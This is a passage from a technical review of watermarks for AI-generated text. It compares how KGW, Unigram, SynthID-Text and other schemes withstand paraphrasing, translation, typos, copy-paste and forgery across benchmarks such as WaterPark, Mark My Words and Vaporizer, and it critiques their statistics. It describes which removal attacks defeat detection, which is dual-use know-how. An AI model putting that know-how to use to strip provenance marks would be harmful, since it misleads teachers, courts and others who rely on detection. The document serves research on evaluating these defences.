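Switching between several keys makes a watermark harder to learn, because a word that is green under one key may be red under another. If each text uses one key, the detector has to try all of them. With ten keys, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% raises the z threshold from about 2.3 to 3.1, so a text needs to be about 1.8 times as long to reach it. If the keys alternate within a text, the detector has less evidence for each one. In Milis and colleagues' tests, going from one key to two raised the success of blind word editing against KGW from 8.6% to 34.4%. Jovanović and colleagues found they could still forge the watermark when the model used several keys.

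However, using several keys can help expose forgeries. Milis and colleagues describe a proposal by Toluwani Aremu and colleagues in which each genuine answer matches only one key. A forger who learns from a mixture of answers tends to produce text that matches several keys. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test that distinguishes forged text from genuine text.

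A longer hash context gives the attacker more combinations to learn. When Milis and colleagues tried to learn their two-key watermark from samples, they could forge it on most texts with a context of two tokens but on at most 3% with three. Jovanović and colleagues often succeeded against KGW with three tokens, however, so context length isn't the only factor. A longer context also makes ordinary editing more damaging to the watermark.

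*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) presents SEEK, a scheme meant to avoid this trade-off. In SEEK, several tokens in a wide context can each support detection independently. The paper reports a better balance between resisting removal and resisting forgery than in earlier schemes.

A company can also add random noise to the detector's scores. Noise as large as the normal variation in z would double the length of text needed to reach the threshold at the same false positive rate. An attacker could average the noise away by submitting the text repeatedly, unless the detector always gives the same answer for the same text. Even then, the attacker might get new answers by making trivial changes to the text. Milis and colleagues suggest giving random answers only near the threshold, which would leave clear cases unaffected, but they haven't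 tested this.

Limiting the number of queries works best against attacks that check one word at a time. Trying 50 possible words at each of 360 positions would take 18,000 queries, which a company could easily block. But an attacker who only wants to know when a paraphrase has escaped detection may need only a few queries. A limit strict enough to stop this attacker would also prevent a teacher from checking one class's essays.

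## One benchmark for ten watermarks: WaterPark and the problem of measurement

An attack's reported success depends on the text's length, the model that wrote it and the detection threshold, so separate studies can't show which watermark survives editing best. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this by running ten watermarks through twelve attacks on one platform, WaterPark, but the ranking still changes with the model.

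### Ten watermarks under the same attacks

The benchmark uses three models: OPT-1.3B, a LLaMA model with about 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-14B. Its five datasets cover tasks such as continuing web text, writing conclusions for papers and answering questions. Liang and colleagues mostly report the TPR at a 1% FPR. They assume that the attacker has samples of watermarked text but can't use the real detector, and that any model the attacker uses is weaker than the one that generated it.

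The table gives the share of texts detected when Qwen wrote conclusions for papers. In the copy-paste test, one watermarked passage makes up 10% of the document. DIPPER was set to change about 40% of the vocabulary.

| Watermark | Unedited | Typos | Synonyms | Copy-paste | DIPPER | Round-trip translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.3% | 22.2% | 88.7% | 0% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 85.7% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
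| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 87.2% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 99.6% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

SynthID-Text did about as badly as KGW. According to figures quoted in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, its detection rate in WaterPark fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after the same DIPPER paraphrase and to 23.2% after translation.

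Liang and colleagues conclude that the less a watermark depends on neighbouring tokens, the better it withstands heavier paraphrasing, as the survival formula predicts. Unigram, which doesn't depend on them at all, does best. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, which depends on a token's position, comes next, and schemes that hash the preceding tokens come last.

Hashing can't explain the whole table, though. Aaronson's scheme hashes three preceding tokens here, yet typos hardly affected it. After copy-pasting, the detector caught 85.7% of the Unigram documents but none of the KGW ones, even though copy-pasting leaves nearly all the contexts intact and so should hurt both schemes about equally.

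One possible reason is that detection rates near 100% don't show how strong a watermark was before the attack. Watermarks with average z-scores of 5 and 11 would both have a TPR above 99%. Adding unwatermarked text until the document is ten times as long would lower those scores to about 1.6 and 3.5. The detector would then catch about a quarter of the documents with the weaker watermark and nearly 90% of those with the stronger one.

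### The same attacks on another model

The results for LLaMA's continuations of web text look very different.

| Watermark | Unedited | Typos | Synonyms | Copy-paste | DIPPER | Round-trip translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 89.6% | 34.0% | 81.8% | 1.4% | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| Unigram | 81.4% | 35.7% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 79.0% | 88.8% | 73.8% | 2.1% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
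| Aaronson's scheme | 99.6% | 55.6% | 98.9% | 5.8% | 62.3% | 81.4% |

Here copy-pasting lowers the detection rates of all four watermarks close to the false positive rate, and Unigram no longer has a clear advantage after typos. Aaronson's scheme does best in most columns, largely because it starts with the strongest watermark.

Converting detection rates into average scores separates a watermark's strength from its robustness. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, DIPPER left Unigram with about 83% of its original score, Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme with 58%, and KGW and Aaronson's scheme with about 53% each. This supports the paper's ranking for paraphrase, although Unigram and Aaronson's scheme have almost identical detection rates after DIPPER.

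The same calculation helps explain why KGW's detection rate after DIPPER was 85.8% for OPT but only 48.5% for Qwen and 33.4% for LLaMA. DIPPER seems to have left about half of the z-score on both Qwen and LLaMA, although the estimate for Qwen is rough because its detection rate before the attack was so close to 100%. If OPT's texts also kept half, their average z-score before the attack would have been about 6.8. That is plausible, since unedited 200-token texts from OPT averaged 8.4 in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' word-replacement experiment.

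OPT's texts have a stronger watermark before editing because the model has more choice between words. Liang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 12.4 for OPT on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 6.2 for Llama 2. The watermark's strength also depends on the task. In unedited Qwen texts marked with SIR, the detector identified 97.8% of paper conclusions but only 56.6% and 63.1% of answers on the two question-answering datasets, where the model has to use particular terms.

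Text length affects detection even without an attack. On OPT, Aaronson's scheme and Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme reached a TPR of 100% with 20 tokens, while Unigram reached about 50%. Above 100 tokens, most schemes were close to 100%. Unigram would therefore look much weaker in a comparison at 20 tokens than in one at 200.

### Results that need checking

Some of the results for Qwen seem to come from very few texts. All 14 of SIR's detection rates after attacks are exact multiples of 2%, which is what tests on 50 texts would give. Ten of Unigram's 14 rates match whole numbers of texts out of 42, including 36 out of 42 for copy-pasting. With 50 texts, a detection rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between schemes mean little.

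The drop in SIR's detection rate after the mildest attack is also suspicious. Contracting verbs, such as changing "do not" to "don't", lowered the rate from 97.8% to 58.0% on Qwen and from 56.6% to 6.6% on LLaMA. But few words in a typical text can change this way, and on OPT the rate stayed at 95.4%. The tests before and after the attack may have used different texts or thresholds. Typos appear to have raised the detection rate of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme on LLaMA by almost ten percentage points, which is also unlikely to be a real effect.

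In its advice to companies, the paper describes Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme as especially resilient to paraphrasing, a category that includes round-trip translation. The table supports this for Qwen, where the detector caught 97.8% of translated texts, but not for OPT or LLaMA, where it caught 15.4% and 1.0%.

### The trade-off with text quality

Liang and colleagues also report a trade-off between text quality and keeping the model's word probabilities unchanged on average. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, Aaronson's and the unbiased watermark all do the latter, and all scored worse on quality than most of the others. Two of these were also among the most robust. But Unigram was robust and scored well on quality, so a company doesn't necessarily have to choose between good text and a durable watermark.

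The quality scores are hard to interpret. They mainly compare a watermarked text with an unwatermarked one, and te Lintelo and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt can differ widely in wording. A low similarity score may therefore mean that the watermark led the model to write a different text that is no worse.

*Mark My Words*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, takes the opposite view. It accepts that a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged is guaranteed not to harm quality, but argues that ordinary prose doesn't need this guarantee because KGW, with suitable settings, causes no noticeable loss.

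### Combining attacks

Two weak attacks can work much better together. Combining swapped words with typos lowered detection by 83 percentage points more than a single attack did for Aaronson's scheme, 65 for KGW, 27 for Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, and 8 for Unigram.

A detection rate can understate how much the first attack weakened a watermark. Suppose that watermarked texts have an average z of 5 and that each of two attacks leaves 60% of the score. After one attack, the average z is 3, and a detector with a 1% FPR still catches about 75% of the texts. After both, the average z is 1.8, and the detector catches only about 30%. A watermark that withstands each attack separately may therefore fail against the two combined.

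### Attacking a substitute detector

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a substitute for the real detector. They trained a classifier to tell watermarked texts from texts by ChatGPT. An attack program then used the classifier to find changes that would make a watermarked text look unmarked. They ran the attack on 500 texts, with up to 100 steps for each. For most schemes, the real detector's success rate fell below 10%. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme was an exception, as 42% of its texts fooled the classifier but not the real detector.

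However, the classifier may have learned to recognise differences between the two models' styles as well as the watermark. The attack also changed so much of the text that the BLEU-1 score between the original and edited versions, which measures how many words they share, was 0.188, slightly lower than after DIPPER. The low detection rates could therefore be partly due to the amount of rewriting, and not just to knowing what to change.

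### One rewrite by ChatGPT

Paraphrasing with ChatGPT was the most damaging test and one of the simplest. For each scheme, the researchers took 100 texts in which the detector had found the watermark and had ChatGPT paraphrase them once at a similar length. Detection fell below 30% for every scheme. A few more rounds brought it below 15% for the most resilient schemes, including Unigram and Aaronson's.

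For KGW, this is much lower than the 56.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured after a ChatGPT paraphrase, also at a 1% FPR. The two studies used different texts and settings, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT had become better at removing watermarks.

Liang and colleagues regard this attack as outside their benchmark's scope, because someone with access to a strong unwatermarked model could ask it to write the text. That makes sense for a student who only needs an essay, but rewording a finished text is easier than producing its content, so a weak model may be good enough to paraphrase a much stronger one. Someone may also want to keep a particular answer after spending hours refining it. A benchmark that leaves out this attack will overestimate how often a watermark survives in practice.

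### When two measures make the same damage look different

Newer studies have used stronger paraphrasers, but differences in their results may come from the measure rather than the attack. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a watermark for open models, reports an AUC of 0.90 or 0.87 after paraphrasing by DIPPER, depending on the settings. For 200-token texts rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B, it reports a TPR of 32% at a nominal 1% FPR after one rewrite and 17% after three.

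Qwen's first rewrite may have done no more damage than DIPPER, though it seems far more damaging. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 correspond to TPRs of about 30% and 23% at a 1% FPR.

*DMark* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting TPRs for both kinds of paraphraser. Its watermark is for diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. The detector caught 72.6% of texts after light paraphrasing by DIPPER, but at best 51.2% after paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano. The paper also gives results at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, so readers can see how much the threshold affects detection.

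### A forensic test with 50-token texts

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* examines whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. The researchers generated 30 texts for each of three schemes, using Qwen2.5-1.5B for KGW and Unigram and Gemma-2-9B for SynthID-Text. Qwen2.5-1.5B then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. The researchers kept only paraphrases that were similar in meaning to the original, different enough in wording, and between half and twice its length.

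| Watermark | Unedited texts detected | Paraphrases of those texts | Paraphrases that lost the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 | 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 59 | 58 |

The removal rates of 98% to 100% are less conclusive than they look because they come from repeated paraphrases of only 20 texts. If a text tends to keep or lose its watermark in every paraphrase, the number of original texts matters more than the number of paraphrases. When no watermark survives in a sample of nine texts, the true survival rate could still be as high as about 28%. In a sample of five, it could be as high as 45%.

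Detection rates were low before the attack because the texts were only 50 tokens long and the threshold for KGW and Unigram was z = 4. With γ = 0.5, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens, or 80%, to reach that threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' texts from OPT averaged about the same proportion, so a detector would miss many 50-token texts even from a model with many plausible next tokens to choose from.

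If the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, KGW's detection rate of 30% implies an average z-score of about 3.5. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would have caught about 87% of the same texts. If the texts had been 200 tokens long and the threshold unchanged, it would have caught more than 99%.

Short texts also exaggerate the effect of paraphrasing. Most of the detected texts probably scored only slightly above 4, so even a small drop in score would have brought them below the threshold. The experiment doesn't show how much of the watermark the paraphrases removed, or whether longer texts would still have been detected after paraphrasing.

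The detector for SynthID-Text gave a firm verdict only if a text's average score was more than 0.03 from 0.5. It gave no firm verdict on 24 of the 30 unedited watermarked texts, and it flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human writing (5.4%). One of the flagged texts was a standard sentence for typing tests. The same margin would cause fewer errors in longer texts.

The study also reports that moving SynthID-Text's threshold by 10% would change 93.6% of the verdicts. But 10% of the 0.5 threshold is 0.05, and the watermarked texts' scores spanned only about 0.07. A shift of 0.05 is therefore very large for this detector, and the result doesn't show that small errors in the threshold matter.

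The false positive results are more relevant to a court. The study opens with a defence lawyer who paraphrases a text and shows that the detector no longer flags it. This wouldn't weaken the evidence from the original document, which still carries the watermark. The court would need to know how often the detector flags text that no model wrote. For KGW and Unigram, the study found no false positives among 237 paraphrases of human writing, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate as high as 1.6%.

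### When half-removed counts as not removed

*Vaporizer* has the opposite problem, because it defines removal so strictly that attacks look weaker than they are. It tests attacks on text from 100 prompts and counts Unigram's watermark as removed only if z falls below 0, and SynthID-Text's only if the average score falls below 0.5. Unmarked text averages close to these values, so even an attack that made watermarked texts indistinguishable from unmarked ones would succeed only about 65% of the time against Unigram and 46% against SynthID-Text.

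The paper gives the average and spread of the scores, which is enough to estimate the results at a 1% false positive rate. The thresholds would be about 2.7 for Unigram and 0.522 for SynthID-Text. The table compares the reported removal rates with the share of attacked texts that a detector would miss at those thresholds if the scores are normally distributed.

| Attack | Unigram, reported | Unigram, estimated | SynthID-Text, reported | SynthID-Text, estimated |
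|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 1% | 16% | 11% | 91% |
| Swapped words | 4% | 7% | 9% | 87% |
| Deleted words | 3% | 10% | 3% | 81% |
| Translation into German and back | 5% | 15% | 2% | 38% |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 23% | 94% | 14% | at least 34% |

*Vaporizer* concludes that Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, was the most effective attack on both schemes. The estimates for Unigram support this, but they suggest that the attack removed the watermark almost completely, rather than succeeding 23% of the time. No text had a z-score above 3.54 after this attack, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed them all.

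Word-by-word edits seem to have damaged SynthID-Text's watermark far more than the reported rates show. They brought nearly all the scores close to the average for unmarked text, but rarely below it.

The figure for Pegasus on SynthID-Text is uncertain because the paraphrases' scores varied more than four times as much as those of unmarked texts. That could happen if Pegasus shortened the texts considerably. The threshold would then have to be higher to keep the FPR at 1%, and the detector might miss more than 90% of the paraphrases.

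The study also tested a scheme that hides a digital signature in the text, and every attack on it succeeded 100% of the time. That rate isn't comparable with the 23% for Unigram, because an attack on the signature succeeds as soon as the signature can't be verified, while an attack on Unigram has to lower the watermark score to the level of unmarked text.

Synonym replacement also introduced grammatical errors, raising the average number per text from about 3 to 31 for Unigram and from about 2 to 24 for SynthID-Text. Pegasus's paraphrases had almost none, though they were also shorter and so had less room for errors.

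### Comparing watermarks at their best settings

WaterPark uses the default settings from each watermark's documentation. *Mark My Words*, a benchmark from Berkeley, instead tests more than 1,200 combinations of schemes and settings, mainly on Llama 2, to find those that keep quality high and need the fewest tokens for detection. It has 296 writing tasks, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

With the best settings, KGW needed a median of about 50 to 60 tokens for detection at the lower temperatures tested. The benchmark tests longer and longer openings of each text until the watermark is detected at a 2% FPR. That rate applies only to each test, and as with WinMax, repeated testing raises the overall false positive rate.

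The benchmark combines the results of its simpler attacks into a single robustness score from 0 to 1. It plots how much quality each attack preserves against how many watermarks survive, then measures the area under the line through the most effective attacks. An attack that removes every watermark but ruins the text therefore has little effect on the score.

However, the score excludes paraphrasing, on the grounds that good paraphrasers can be costly or hard to obtain, or may add watermarks of their own. A method could earn the highest possible score even when GPT-3.5 removed up to 70% of its watermarks. A company that relied on this score alone could choose a watermark that usually disappears after a single paraphrase.

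In separate tests of the two best schemes, paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 removed at least 60% of the watermarks, according to the results section, but the introduction gives a figure of only 50% for the best scheme. Translation into Russian and back removed fewer than 20% at all but one temperature.

Different test settings may explain why that last result seems to contradict WaterPark, where translation reduced detection of KGW from 99.3% to 22.2% on Qwen. The Berkeley researchers set KGW's δ to 5 at most temperatures, compared with 2 in WaterPark. Raising δ from 2 to 5 increases a green token's weight about 20-fold. They also used longer texts, a looser threshold and a different translator, so we can't tell from these results whether Russian is an easier test than the language WaterPark used.

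A third approach is to adjust all the watermarks to the same detection strength before comparing them. The WaterBench benchmark does this before comparing text quality, according to *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*. The same step would improve comparisons of robustness. In WaterPark's tests on LLaMA, Aaronson's scheme started with a detection rate of 99.6% and Unigram with 81.4%, so their rates after an attack partly reflect that difference. Matching average scores would work better than matching detection rates, which can't distinguish between strong watermarks.

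*MarkLLM* (2024) is an open-source toolkit that its developers used to test nine schemes for detection, robustness and text quality. It lets researchers repeat an experiment without rewriting the code for each scheme, but they still have to choose the text length, model and threshold. The low detection rates in the forensic study, which used MarkLLM, came mainly from those choices.

### What a comparable result has to state

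A study that reports a removal rate should give the length of the texts in tokens before and after the attack, since some paraphrasers shorten them. Ideally, it should include results at several lengths. It should also report the number of original texts separately from the number of rewrites, since ten paraphrases of one text provide less information than one paraphrase of each of ten texts.

The paper should also describe how much choice the model had between words. Researchers can report the average entropy per token, along with the temperature and the average detection score before the attack. The model's size is not a substitute for this information, because *Mark My Words* found more entropy in Mistral than in Llama 2, although both have 7 billion parameters.

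Researchers should measure the false positive rate on unmarked text that has been through the same attack, as te Lintelo and colleagues did with paraphrases. This matters most for translation. Researchers should also state the threshold and fix it before the attack, which Han and colleagues didn't do in their tests of SynthID-Text.

Naming the paraphrasing model isn't enough to describe an attacker's strength, because the number of rounds, the number of attempts per text and the share of words changed also affect the result. An attacker who can make 15 paraphrases and keep the best one is stronger than one who makes a single attempt.

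Papers should describe the attacker's knowledge separately. In their MarkSec toolkit, Li and colleagues separate attacks that work directly on a text from those that first learn something about the watermark and reuse it. They also point out that detectors differ in what they return and even in whether a high or low score indicates a watermark. A paper should therefore say whether the attacker knew the published design, had samples of the model's output or could query the detector. A paraphraser trained against the scheme belongs in a different category from an ordinary chatbot, even if both have the same number of parameters.

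Finally, a study should report how many texts both escaped detection and kept their meaning. Separate averages for detection and similarity can hide that the texts that escaped were the ones the attack damaged most. A similarity score also needs a baseline, such as the score for two independent answers to the same prompt, and people should check a sample of the texts for changed facts.

Publishing the detection score of every text before and after the attack would make many of these problems easier to solve. Other researchers could then calculate the TPR at any FPR, see whether a few texts account for most of the survivors, and estimate how much longer the texts would have to be. For *Vaporizer*, averages and standard deviations alone were enough to change the apparent ranking of the attacks on SynthID-Text.
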